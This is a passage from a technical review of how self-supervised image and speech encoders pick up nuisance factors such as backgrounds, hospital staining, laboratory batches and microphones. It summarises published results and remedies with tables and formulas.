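Balanced labels are not always enough. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* also tests classifying men and women in composite pictures, using a training set that mostly places women in kitchens and men on construction sites. Balanced retraining raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 23.4% to 66.8%, but average accuracy was still only 74.2%. The representation may contain limited information for this task, or a linear classifier may be unable to extract it.

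### Labels, captions or neither

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, report linear probes on four encoders of similar size. Their hardest test, Spawrious, has four dog breeds. In the training set, each breed appears in only one environment, such as bulldogs in forests, and the test set swaps the environments. The table gives average accuracy (%). EVA-02 combines several training methods.

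| Encoder | ImageNet | Waterbirds | Spawrious |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.0 | 95.5 | 78.1 |
| EVA-02 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 50.1 |
| CLIP | 78.7 | 86.0 | 50.4 |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.5 | 74.3 | 35.8 |

DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 are both self-supervised, and their scores differ by 6.5 points on ImageNet but by 42 points on Spawrious. Breed and environment both predict the Spawrious labels perfectly, so a probe trained on those labels could use either, and which one it uses depends on the structure of the representation. DINOv2's score suggests that differences between breeds are prominent in its representation, which fits Holstege and colleagues' account of why probes rely on some directions more than others.

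*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports group accuracies on Waterbirds for supervised encoders as well, before and after removing selected components of each encoder. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Encoder | Trained with | Original encoder | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | Labels | 73.3 | 81.5 |
| MaxViT | Labels | 77.7 | 81.4 |
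| Swin | Labels | 83.4 | 87.1 |
| DINO | No labels | 80.0 | 91.1 |
| DINOv2 | No labels | 96.7 | 97.8 |
| CLIP | Captions | 50.7 | 74.4 |

DINO is 7 points ahead of DeiT but 3 points behind Swin, so the absence of labels does not alone determine the ranking. The improvement after removal is further evidence that the encoders held more information about the birds than the original predictions used. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) also found that DINO relied less on features outside the annotated object than two other models with the same architecture, at least on correctly classified images.

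DINOv2's lead is harder to attribute to the absence of labels. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that fine-tuning DINOv2 beat earlier robustness methods on MetaShift and Waterbirds, while fine-tuning the same architecture pre-trained on ImageNet did not. The paper credits self-supervision, but DINOv2 was also trained on about a hundred times as many images as ImageNet contains, and the comparison does not separate the effect of self-supervision from that of the additional data.

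CLIP-type encoders may score lower because captions often describe backgrounds, so training encourages the encoder to represent them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* offers a geometric explanation. It measured the cosine between the representation of a composite picture and the sum of the representations of its object and background, encoded separately. The average cosine was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP, 0.73 for MAE and 0.66 for DINOv2, using base or large networks. A high value could mean that the encoder adds the background's representation to the object's almost unchanged.

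However, the measure does not establish this. Let $c$ be the cosine between the separate representations of object and background. An encoder that ignored the background completely would score $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is 0.71 for $c=0$ and 0.89 for $c=0.6$. Representations from CLIP-type models occupy a narrow cone, so $c$ tends to be high, which may explain part of their high score.

### Do larger models and more data help?

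On Waterbirds, Rammohan and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the DINOv2 encoder, from 72.7% for the smallest (21 million parameters) to 84.0% and 89.3% for two intermediate sizes and 92.8% for the largest (1.1 billion). The smallest encoder's accuracy also rose to 81.6% when it was given a higher-resolution image, and to 78.7% when the image was instead cropped to the centre, where the birds usually are. Larger encoders may therefore do better partly because they represent the bird in more detail, and not only because they give the background less weight.

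In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 image-caption models with short descriptions instead of a probe and found much less benefit from size. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means that ranking the models by size and by accuracy gives the same order.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
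|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

In 26 comparisons that changed only network size, the larger network was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet, 0.6 points worse on CelebA and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were erratic. As one series of models grew, worst-group accuracy went from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0% and 78.4%. The wording of the descriptions may contribute to this, since using a broader set of phrasings raised the correlation with size from 0.05 to 0.19.

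These results do not directly contradict those for DINOv2, because Rammohan and colleagues trained probes with labels, tested one nuisance factor instead of the two in UrbanCars, and compared models from one self-supervised family.

Sarridis and colleagues also conclude that curating the data can raise scores by up to 25 points. They compare models trained on the curated DFNDR-2B collection, which averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, with models trained on the similarly large but unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B, which averaged 54.1%. But the two groups of models also differ in architecture. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and on its unfiltered counterpart of the same size, CommonPool-1B, both averaged 62.0%. Models trained on two other curated collections scored lower than those trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B. The effect of curation seems to depend on what the filter selects.

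In the generated scenes of Gairola and colleagues, encoders trained on more data had a larger accuracy gap between typical and atypical scenes. The gap was 19.3 points for the original DINO, 21.5 for DINOv2 and 23.9 for DINOv3. A weaker encoder can have a smaller gap because it is less accurate in typical scenes, so the growing gap does not necessarily mean that newer encoders do worse in atypical ones. It does show that they improved more in typical scenes than in atypical ones.

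Finer distinctions also remain difficult. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* tested a DINOv2 model on 200 bird species instead of two broad groups. Accuracy was 91.6% on ordinary photographs and 68.4% on unfamiliar backgrounds.

The cause of errors on natural photographs is not always so clear. CounterAnimals compares animals in common and uncommon surroundings, such as polar bears on ice and on grass, and its designers attribute the drop in CLIP's accuracy mainly to the background. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traced which image regions affected the predictions and concluded that the errors had more to do with viewpoint, the animal's size and confusion between similar species.

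## What happens when the nuisance factor is a laboratory batch, a hospital or a microphone?

Nuisance factors are harder to separate from content in microscope slides and sound recordings than in photographs, where a landbird can appear on water and recolouring leaves the bird's shape intact. Two crops of one slide share its stain and scanner, and two segments of one recording share its microphone and room. Both views in a positive pair then have the same nuisance factors, so theorems about nuisance specific to each view do not apply. An encoder that optimised the training objective perfectly would keep information about the stain as reliably as information about the tissue.

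Augmentation can break this agreement only to the extent that it imitates the real variation. Colour jitter shifts the colours of the whole image, whereas a different staining procedure may darken the cell nuclei but hardly change the tissue around them. For speech, engineers add background noise and echo. Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling*, argue that these additions do not reproduce the variety among real recordings of one speaker.

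In pathology, recent work has measured the effect of the nuisance factor and adjusted encoders after training. In cell microscopy and speech, where the same treatment or speaker appears in many images or recordings, researchers have changed how they form training pairs.

### Neighbours from the same hospital

Pathologists stain thin slices of tissue and scan them. Hospitals differ in their dyes, procedures and scanners, so each hospital's slides have a recognisable look. Many diagnostic tools now build on a few large encoders, mostly self-supervised, called pathology foundation models.

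De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten public models in January 2025. They took 2,000 small patches from slides of five cancer types and five medical centres, and found the 50 patches whose representations were closest to each one. Their robustness index compares two counts:

$$\text{robustness index}=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{\sum_i H_i}$$

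Here $T_i$ is the number of patch $i$'s 50 neighbours with the same cancer type, $H_i$ is the number from the same centre, and both sums run over all patches. If, on average, 30 of the 50 neighbours share the patch's cancer type and 36 share its centre, the index is 0.83.

Virchow2 was the only model to score above 1, at 1.2. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, UNI2-h 0.93 and the older UNI 0.88. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, below the 0.84 of the model it was meant to improve on.

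Even random vectors would score about 1 on this dataset, because two patches picked at random share a cancer type with probability 0.21 and a centre with the same probability. Neighbours that share both attributes also pull the ratio towards 1, because they count in both sums.

The centre also affected predictions. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours, then checked which centres the neighbours with the wrong class came from. They used only breast and colon cancer, for which all five centres had supplied slides, so 20% of these neighbours would come from the patch's own centre by chance. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones came from the patch's own centre.

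A linear classifier identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy and the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. The models that were best at identifying cancer type also tended to be best at identifying the centre. Some of their apparent skill at cancer type may come from identifying the centre, because only 20 of the 25 combinations of centre and cancer type occur in the data. But a more detailed representation would also improve both scores.

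### A margin for every sample

A later version of the index, from the public benchmark PathoROB, counts only neighbours that show the same kind of tissue from another hospital (matches) or another kind of tissue from the same hospital (distractors). The index is the share of matches among these neighbours, so it runs from 0 to 1 and is not comparable with the 2025 scores.

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) show in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that this version can leave out most of the data. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches of lymph-node tissue from two hospitals, only 10% to 46% of the patches had a match or a distractor among their 11 nearest neighbours. The first match or distractor typically appeared at rank 149. The excluded patches differ between encoders, so the index compares encoders on different patches.

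Their alternative searches outwards until it has found five matches and five distractors for each patch. With $d_{\text{match}}$ and $d_{\text{distractor}}$ for the average distances to them, the margin is

$$\text{margin}=\frac{d_{\text{distractor}}-d_{\text{match}}}{d_{\text{distractor}}+d_{\text{match}}}$$

A margin of 0.20 means the distractors are 1.5 times as far away as the matches. A negative margin means the patch lies closer to the wrong tissue from its own hospital than to the right tissue from another hospital. The table covers seven of the 20 pathology encoders and a DINOv2 encoder trained on ordinary photographs. The accuracies are percentages and come from votes among nearest neighbours.

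| Encoder | Accuracy, tumour or normal | Accuracy, which hospital | Median margin | Patches with margin of 0 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| CONCH | 97.1 | 95.4 | 0.20 | 22.5 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.19 | 9.2 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | −0.03 | 65.1 |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
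| DINOv2 (photographs) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

Thirteen of the 20 pathology encoders had a positive median margin, but every encoder had a negative average margin on its worst tenth of patches. This was also true on two other datasets, where the medians were generally higher. Hibou-L and CONCH recognised tumours equally well but are at opposite ends of the table, so comparing their tumour accuracy on these two hospitals would not have been enough to tell them apart.

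DINOv2 had a higher median margin than 11 of the pathology encoders, although it was probably trained on few tissue slides, if any, and was less accurate at recognising tumours. Many encoders seem to have learned features of both the tissue and the hospital from training on slides, as one would expect if positive pairs always share a stain. The encoders also differ in size and training data, so this comparison is only suggestive.

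The training method does not explain the ranking by itself. Virchow2 and Hibou-L both used DINOv2's method on more than a million slides. CONCH learned from images with captions, which presumably describe tissue more often than scanners. But MUSK, another encoder trained with captions, had a median of only 0.04.

The margin adds little to a simpler way of ranking encoders, which is by how accurately their representations identify the hospital. Grisi and colleagues report that the two rankings are almost exactly the reverse of each other, with a rank correlation of −0.94. The margin is mainly useful for finding individual patches at risk. It requires hospital labels, so it cannot detect a nuisance factor that nobody has recorded.

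### Adjusting a finished encoder

Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten pathology encoders without diagnostic labels to make them less sensitive to stain and scanner. Every encoder improved, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. On Camelyon, Phikon-v2 rose from 0.02 to 0.70 and Midnight-12k from 0.48 to 0.91, while the original Phikon reached only 0.24.

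Fine-tuning used no slides from the Camelyon hospitals, so the improvement carried over to unfamiliar hospitals. After fine-tuning, an automatic grouping of Phikon-v2's representations matched tumour and normal tissue rather than hospitals. Agreement with the hospital fell from 0.46 to 0.01 and agreement with the tissue class rose from 0.00 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A classifier might still be able to read the hospital from the representations, because the grouping reflects only their main differences.

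Removing the hospital's influence did not generally reduce accuracy on other tasks. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The 43% gain in performance that Filiot and colleagues report is a measure of how far the encoders moved up in rankings. The scores on these two benchmarks rose by about 3%.

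One study examined the effect of the scanner using 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. The test was to find the same piece of tissue in another scanner's images, among neighbouring pieces that look much alike. Fine-tuning the encoder H-optimus-0 raised its retrieval score from 0.91 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1. The tuned network also matched images well about eight layers earlier than the original did.

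Filiot and colleagues conclude that correcting only the final vectors would not completely remove the scanner's influence. That is plausible, but their layer-by-layer comparison does not test such a correction. They also do not explain the fine-tuning procedure in the paper's main text, so other groups cannot easily repeat the work, though they can test the two tuned encoders the team released.

Pathology encoders have therefore improved since January 2025, at least in how they arrange slides. Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the index does not measure how many diagnoses change when a tool moves to a new hospital.

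### What a batch effect looks like in cells

Cell biologists can study the same problem under more controlled conditions. They grow cells in small wells on a plate, give each well a drug or switch off a gene, and photograph the cells after adding fluorescent dyes. A laboratory batch is a set of plates that they process together. (It is unrelated to a training batch, the set of images that a network processes together.)

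*RxRx1* (Sypetkowski, Rezanejad and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset from one experiment repeated in 51 laboratory batches, at least a week apart. Each batch includes the same 1,108 genetic treatments, and the batches together cover four cell types. Although the laboratory controlled temperature, humidity and concentrations, images of different treatments from the same batch can look more alike than images of the same treatment from different batches.

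A network trained with labels identified the treatment in 91.1% of new images from familiar batches and 75.1% of images from unfamiliar ones. Adversarial training to remove batch information from the representation reduced a batch classifier's accuracy from 59.2% to 1.8%, about the level of guessing, but it also lowered treatment accuracy on unfamiliar batches to 71.2%. The network had learned to remove the differences among its training batches, and this did not carry over to new ones.

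Rescaling the network's internal values separately for each laboratory batch worked much better, scoring 87.1% on unfamiliar batches, even though a classifier could still identify the batch 16.4% of the time. It suits RxRx1 because every batch contains all the treatments, so differences between the batches' averages are mostly technical. If a batch contained only one treatment, rescaling could also remove that treatment's effect.

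### Positive pairs from different wells

If two images show the same treatment in different batches, stain and lighting no longer help to match them. In *Efficient Cell Painting Image Representation Learning via Cross-Well Aligned Masked Siamese Network*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) form positive pairs from two wells with the same treatment, which can come from different batches but do not have to. Their method hides 15% of the patches in one image and trains the encoder to give both images similar patterns of similarity to 1,024 learned reference vectors.

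Forming these pairs requires a record of which well received which treatment, so the method is not purely self-supervised, although laboratories usually have this record anyway.

Huang, Liao and colleagues trained an encoder on about 200,000 images of cells exposed to drugs, then tested it on a separate dataset of cells in which researchers had switched off genes. They selected the gene pairs whose images were most or least alike and counted how many known biological relationships were among them. The table gives the share of known relationships they found, according to each of four databases.

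| Training method | CORUM | hu.MAP | Reactome | StringDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.107 | 0.111 | 0.107 | 0.115 |
| Matching, same well | 0.281 | 0.330 | 0.130 | 0.261 |
| Matching, different wells | 0.386 | 0.447 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| Reconstruction, same well | 0.338 | 0.408 | 0.137 | 0.303 |
| Reconstruction, different wells | 0.348 | 0.443 | 0.135 | 0.309 |
| CellProfiler (hand-designed features) | 0.361 | 0.444 | 0.160 | 0.330 |

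Matching did worse than reconstruction when the pairs came from the same well. Using different wells improved matching on all four databases but made little difference to reconstruction on three of them. The reconstruction method, a variant of MAE, still has to reproduce the target image's stain and brightness, so training still favours encoding them when the wells differ. Changing the pair did cut the training time from 109 to 14 GPU hours.

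CellProfiler, software that measures shapes, textures and intensities by fixed rules with no learning, did about as well as the best trained encoder on three of the databases. Cross-well pairs corrected a serious weakness of standard matching, but in this test they gave only a small advantage over CellProfiler.

### Negatives from the same batch

MICON, the method in *Integrating chemical structures as treatments improves representations of microscopy images* (Yu, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), also takes positives with the same treatment from anywhere in the dataset, but it changes the negatives as well. Its negatives include untreated control wells from the same plate as the treated ones or, failing that, from the same laboratory batch. The loss is a version of InfoNCE that averages over all the anchor's positives.

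Suppose an encoder records only the stain. A control from the anchor's plate then has similarity 1 to the anchor, while a positive from another laboratory might have similarity 0. With a temperature of 0.1, 64 images in the training batch and no other image that matches the anchor's stain, the loss is about 10, which is worse than the 4.1 from random guessing. Relying on the stain therefore doesn't help the encoder, just as relying on a static background doesn't help when all the negatives come from the same video clip.

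MICON also trains a second network to predict how a drug will change the representation of untreated cells, given the drug's chemical structure. Adding this network contributed less than the choice of pairs. In the test below, it raised accuracy from 56.6% to 62.2% for images from familiar laboratories, counting only neighbours from other batches.

Yu and colleagues tested whether an image's nearest neighbour from another laboratory batch, or from another laboratory, showed the same treatment. With eight treatments, guessing would give 12.5%. All the test images came from batches the encoders had not been trained on, and in the last two columns the laboratory was also new. Accuracies are in per cent.

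| Method | Familiar laboratory: neighbour from another batch | Familiar laboratory: neighbour from another laboratory | New laboratory: neighbour from another batch | New laboratory: neighbour from another laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CellProfiler | 36.6 | 9.3 | 39.3 | 7.3 |
| SimCLR | 37.8 | 16.6 | 34.5 | 9.1 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 42.4 | 19.2 | 33.5 | 11.0 |
| MICON | 62.2 | 28.4 | 51.6 | 11.3 |

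MICON scored far higher than the other methods in three of the columns. In a new laboratory, SimCLR and DINOv3 scored below CellProfiler when the neighbour could come from the same laboratory, so their earlier advantage may have depended on familiar conditions. When the neighbour had to come from another laboratory, every method did worse than guessing. This can happen if one laboratory's images of a drug systematically resemble another's images of a different drug.

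These figures are for uncorrected representations. Biologists usually rescale each plate's representations using its control wells, and this substantially improved all the methods. A separate table in the paper lists 32.5% for MICON in the hardest setting, apparently after this correction. With the correction, SimCLR and DINOv3 were no better than CellProfiler in almost all tests, while MICON was significantly better than CellProfiler in six of eight.

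MICON's advantage also extended to new drugs. It found the right treatment in another batch 4.9% of the time, against 3.5% for CellProfiler and 2.2% for SimCLR, when choosing from 485 treatments, 301 of which it had been trained on. But on a separate dataset, it was no better than SimCLR at grouping drugs that act in similar ways. The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from same-batch negatives and how much from cross-batch positives. For both MICON and SimCLR, only a new last layer was trained on top of a frozen ImageNet network, so training a whole encoder might give different results.

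In *CellPainTR*, Caruzzo and Ye (2025) separated the steps more clearly. They trained a network on CellProfiler measurements, first to predict hidden values, then to match the same drug within one laboratory, and finally to match it across laboratories. The table gives their combined scores on familiar laboratories. Higher scores are better.

| Stage | Mixing of batches | Biological information |
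|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Predicting hidden values | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Matching within laboratories | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| Matching across laboratories | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Matching across laboratories mixed the batches better but lost some of the biological information gained in the previous stage. On a dataset from an unfamiliar laboratory, the final network raised the biological score from 0.08 to 0.15, which is still low. The comparison was difficult because the two datasets had only 275 measurements in common.

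### The microphone as a shortcut

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. Standard SSL methods take both members of a positive pair from one utterance. VoxCeleb2, the usual training set, contains about 1.09 million utterances from 145,569 recordings of 5,994 speakers, or roughly 24 recordings per speaker.

An encoder can do well on the matching task by identifying only the recording. With 255 randomly chosen negatives, about 0.2% of anchors have a negative from the same recording, if all recordings are equally long. About 4% have a negative from the same speaker. An encoder that identifies the recording's sound therefore finds the positive slightly more often than one that identifies only the speaker.

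The better way to remove this shortcut is to take positives from different recordings. Taking negatives from the same recording would also remove it, as it did for a speaker's voice in the experiments on speech sounds. But those negatives would have the same voice, and here the encoder should learn the voice.

Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, do this without speaker labels. They first train an encoder in the usual way and assume that it places segments of the same recording closest together, other recordings of the same speaker further away, and other speakers furthest away. They then sort the utterances into 25,000 clusters and take each anchor's positive from the cluster nearest to its own. As training continues, they repeat the clustering with the improved representations.

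The table gives, in per cent, the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person.

| Source of the positive | SimCLR | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Same utterance | 6.30 | 3.07 |
| Neighbouring cluster | 2.57 | 2.53 |
| Another recording of the same speaker, from labels | 1.72 | 2.36 |

A network trained fully with speaker labels had an error rate of 1.34%. Taking positives from neighbouring clusters cut SimCLR's error by 59% and DINO's by 18%. DINO doesn't use negatives, which may make it less dependent on the recording, just as BYOL was less dependent on colour than SimCLR. When positives were chosen from labels, SimCLR did better than DINO, so much of DINO's usual lead appears to come from relying less on the recording.

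Tests with a smaller network support the assumption about distances. With 25,000 clusters, positives from the anchor's own cluster gave an error rate of 7.30%, and positives from the nearest other cluster gave 5.80%. The anchor's own cluster probably contains many utterances from the same recording. However, Lepage and Dehak chose these settings on the same test set they used for the final results, so the gains may be slightly too high.

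The method also misses the hardest cases. If two recordings of the same person sound so different that the encoder already places them far apart, the clustering will not pair them. This may explain part of the gap between 2.57% and 1.72% for SimCLR.

*Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) confirms the main effect across several SSL methods. All of them improved when positives came from different recordings of the same speaker, and their representations then contained less information about the recording.

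### When batch and biology coincide

All these methods need data in which the same content appears under different conditions. Suppose every cancer slide comes from hospital A and every healthy slide from hospital B. One encoder responds only to the tissue and outputs one vector for cancer and another for healthy tissue. A second encoder responds only to the stain and outputs the same two vectors for hospitals A and B. The two encoders give identical outputs on every training image, so under any pairing rule the one that recognises cancer has the same loss as the one that recognises the stain.

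Less extreme data leave some useful pairs. Take two hospitals and two tissue classes, all equally common, and let $V$ be the correlation between hospital and class. Two randomly chosen slides of the same class then come from different hospitals with probability

$$\frac{1-V^2}{2}$$

This is 50% for $V=0$, 37.5% for $V=0.5$, 9.5% for $V=0.9$ and zero for $V=1$. A method can select such pairs deliberately even when they are rare, but it then has to reuse the same few slides.

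An encoder trained on other data can reduce the damage, because hospital and disease may not coincide in that data. Grisi and colleagues tested this by training probes on frozen encoders while raising $V$ from 0 to 1. In one test, probes detected prostate cancer in slides from two hospitals. Averaged over the range of $V$, they lost 7.8% of their above-chance accuracy with the encoder PRISM and 24.5% with Prov-GigaPath. Across the 20 patch encoders, those with higher margins generally lost less, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar hospitals.

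Removing the hospital's influence afterwards can also remove information about disease. De Jong and colleagues point out that hospitals treat different groups of patients, so the hospital is often correlated with medically relevant properties such as cancer risk.

The most reliable solution is to separate the two factors when collecting the data. RxRx1, for example, repeats every treatment in every batch. Hospitals cannot choose which diseases are imaged on which scanner, but laboratories can process similar tissue in several ways. The PLISM dataset, which Filiot and colleagues used to study scanner effects, contains consecutive slices of the same tissue samples, stained under 13 conditions and scanned on seven scanners, so matched images differ almost entirely because of the stain or the scanner.

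## Which remedies reduce reliance on nuisance factors, and what do they cost?

Laboratories can sometimes separate the nuisance factor from the content when they collect data. Developers who receive a finished dataset have to change the training instead. If they can name the nuisance factor, they may be able to change it between views, and labels for it, even a few dozen, allow them to choose which images to pull together. If they don't know what it is, they have to rely on indirect signs, such as which images the encoder is slow to match.

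### Changing a known nuisance factor between views

Colour distortion is the easiest remedy to apply, since it needs only a simple image operation and no labels. Removing it lowered SimCLR's ImageNet accuracy by 22 points. But this approach works only for factors that a simple operation can imitate, and no such operation can change a bird's background from a lake to a forest.

*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) uses an image generator to replace the backgrounds in Waterbirds photographs. One network locates the bird from its class name, a second traces its outline, and a third generates a new background from a written prompt, such as a misty lake or a forest floor. The method then pastes the original bird back in, so that only the background differs. Each photograph yields four new versions,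 two with water and two with land.

Contrastive training starts from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and uses two versions of the same bird as a positive pair. The last step is fine-tuning with labels using GroupDRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which gives the most weight to the groups with the highest loss. The table compares the resulting worst-group accuracy (%) with that of other methods. The MetaShift test images used here show cats and dogs on shelves, a setting absent from training. The NICO++ test images show foxes and wolves in autumn scenes and dim light, settings deliberately left out of the prompts.

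| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with labels | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| Retraining only the last layer on balanced data | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| Recombining parts of existing images | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Repainted backgrounds with paired versions | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

On Waterbirds and NICO++, repainting leads by 0.1 points, less than the variation between runs. Its lead on MetaShift is larger, at 3.4 points, but results there varied by about 2 points. When Yadav and colleagues left out the contrastive stage and used the repainted images only for fine-tuning, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% that GroupDRO reached on the original photographs. Most of the improvement over ordinary training on this dataset therefore probably comes from the group labels.

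It is also unclear which groups the fine-tuning balanced. According to the text, each repainted image is labelled by its new background, but the listed group sizes for Waterbirds are exactly five times the original ones, as if every image had kept its old label.

Repainting requires generating many images. The 4,756 Waterbirds photographs required 19,024, and repainting ImageNet the same way would require more than five million. The method also needs class labels to find the objects and group labels for fine-tuning, so it doesn't solve the problem for a purely unlabelled dataset.

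A developer who knows the nuisance factor can also leave the images unchanged and choose which ones to compare, for example by pairing positives across laboratory batches or drawing negatives from the same video clip.

### Making the features already in use less helpful

When nobody has identified the nuisance factor, one option is to make matching harder in whatever way is currently easy for the encoder. Qiang and colleagues use an estimated nuisance variable to build matched batches of similar images. Robinson and colleagues instead change the representations, a method they call implicit feature modification (IFM).

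Suppose an encoder matches images by colour, so that an anchor's vector mostly records its colour. IFM shifts the positive's vector by a distance $\varepsilon$ away from the anchor's direction and shifts each negative's vector by $\varepsilon$ towards it. Among all shifts of at most this length, these raise the loss the most. Because the anchor's vector has length 1, they lower the similarity $q_+$ by $\varepsilon$ and raise every $q_i$ by $\varepsilon$:

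$$\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon=\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\frac{\exp((q_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)}{\exp((q_+-\varepsilon)/\tau)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\exp((q_i+\varepsilon)/\tau)}\right]$$

Training minimises the average of this loss and the ordinary one. The change takes two lines of code and adds no noticeable computation.

To see what the shifts do, Robinson and colleagues found the real photograph whose representation was closest to the shifted vector. For a picture of a car, a shift of 0.1 led to a different car with a similar pose and colour, while a shift of 1 led to a different type of vehicle in another pose and colour.

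IFM multiplies the weight of every negative by $e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}$, as dividing the fraction through by its numerator shows. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\tau=0.1$, this factor is 7.4. In the earlier example of an encoder that keeps only nine bits of colour, learning to tell all the images apart would lower $\mathcal{L}_\varepsilon$ by 1.99, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary loss. At $\tau=0.5$ the factor is 1.5, and the reduction stays at about 0.01.

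IFM performed better in experiments than this example suggests. On Trifeature, it improved probe accuracy for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested, including 0.5. Lower temperatures and hard negatives had improved accuracy for shape and texture but reduced it for colour.

The gains on ordinary photographs were small. MoCo-v2's accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 80.4% to between 80.7% and 81.1%, depending on $\varepsilon$. On lung scans, the share of variance explained in one measure of breathing capacity rose from 0.57 to 0.62, but results for several other medical outcomes hardly changed.

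Zhang and colleagues make the dominant feature unhelpful more directly. They train a SimCLR encoder, then cluster the images by their representations. If colour dominates, the images in each cluster have similar colours. They then train another encoder with negatives only from the anchor's cluster, where colour no longer identifies the positive. After three stages, they concatenate the three encoders' vectors. A later encoder may lose colour, as happens with any very hard negatives, but the first encoder's part of the combined vector still contains it.

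They also tested IFM, so this is the most useful comparison of the two methods. The table gives linear-probe accuracy in per cent. The last two attributes come from the images described earlier that combine CIFAR-10 pictures with MNIST digits.

| Attribute | SimCLR | IFM | Staged learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature, shape | 81 | 99 | 100 |
| CelebA, black hair | 84 | 82 | 85 |
| CelebA, smiling | 75 | 70 | 79 |
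| CelebA, gender | 94 | 93 | 95 |
| Combined images, CIFAR-10 picture | 29 | 11 | 87 |
| Combined images, MNIST digit | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| Average, including Trifeature colour and texture | 83 | 82 | 93 |

IFM fixed the problem with shape but made the missing CIFAR-10 pictures even harder to recover, and its average was no better than SimCLR's. Staged learning matched or beat SimCLR on every attribute.

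Staged learning trained for 600 epochs in total, compared with 200 for SimCLR and IFM, and produced a vector three times as long. The comparison does not include three ordinary SimCLR encoders joined together, but another experiment suggests that joining encoders is not enough. With two clusters per stage instead of five, the encoders kept missing the CIFAR-10 pictures through stage 4, then abruptly switched to them at stage 5.

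The number of stages is limited because every cluster must contain at least one full training batch. With $K$ clusters per stage, $N$ stages, $M$ images and batches of size $b$, the condition is $K^N\le M/b$. For ImageNet with batches of 8,192, $M/b$ is about 156, which allows three stages of five clusters (125) but not four (625).

Zhang and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP. Its average accuracy on pairs of images that differ in one respect rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but the method made the image encoder 75% larger. Accuracy on the direction an object faces fell from 26.7% to 6.7%. The scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so this drop seems to reflect only three test items.

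Staged learning helps when the content is missing from the representation, but the first encoder's output still contains the nuisance factor. A probe trained on biased labels can therefore still use it.

### Giving more weight to images that break the correlation

SimCLR is slower to match the two views of an image that breaks a correlation, and *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling* uses this delay to find such images without labels. For image $i$, let $s_i$ be a running average of the similarity between its two views. After a warm-up period, training draws each image with a probability proportional to

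$$h(s_i)=\max\big(0,\;s^*-\gamma(s_i-s^*)\big)$$

where $s^*$ is a low percentile of all the similarities and $\gamma$ is a constant, usually above 1. With $s^*=0.5$ and $\gamma=2$, for example, an image with similarity 0.4 has weight 0.7, an image with similarity 0.6 has weight 0.3, and training skips images with similarity 0.75 or more.

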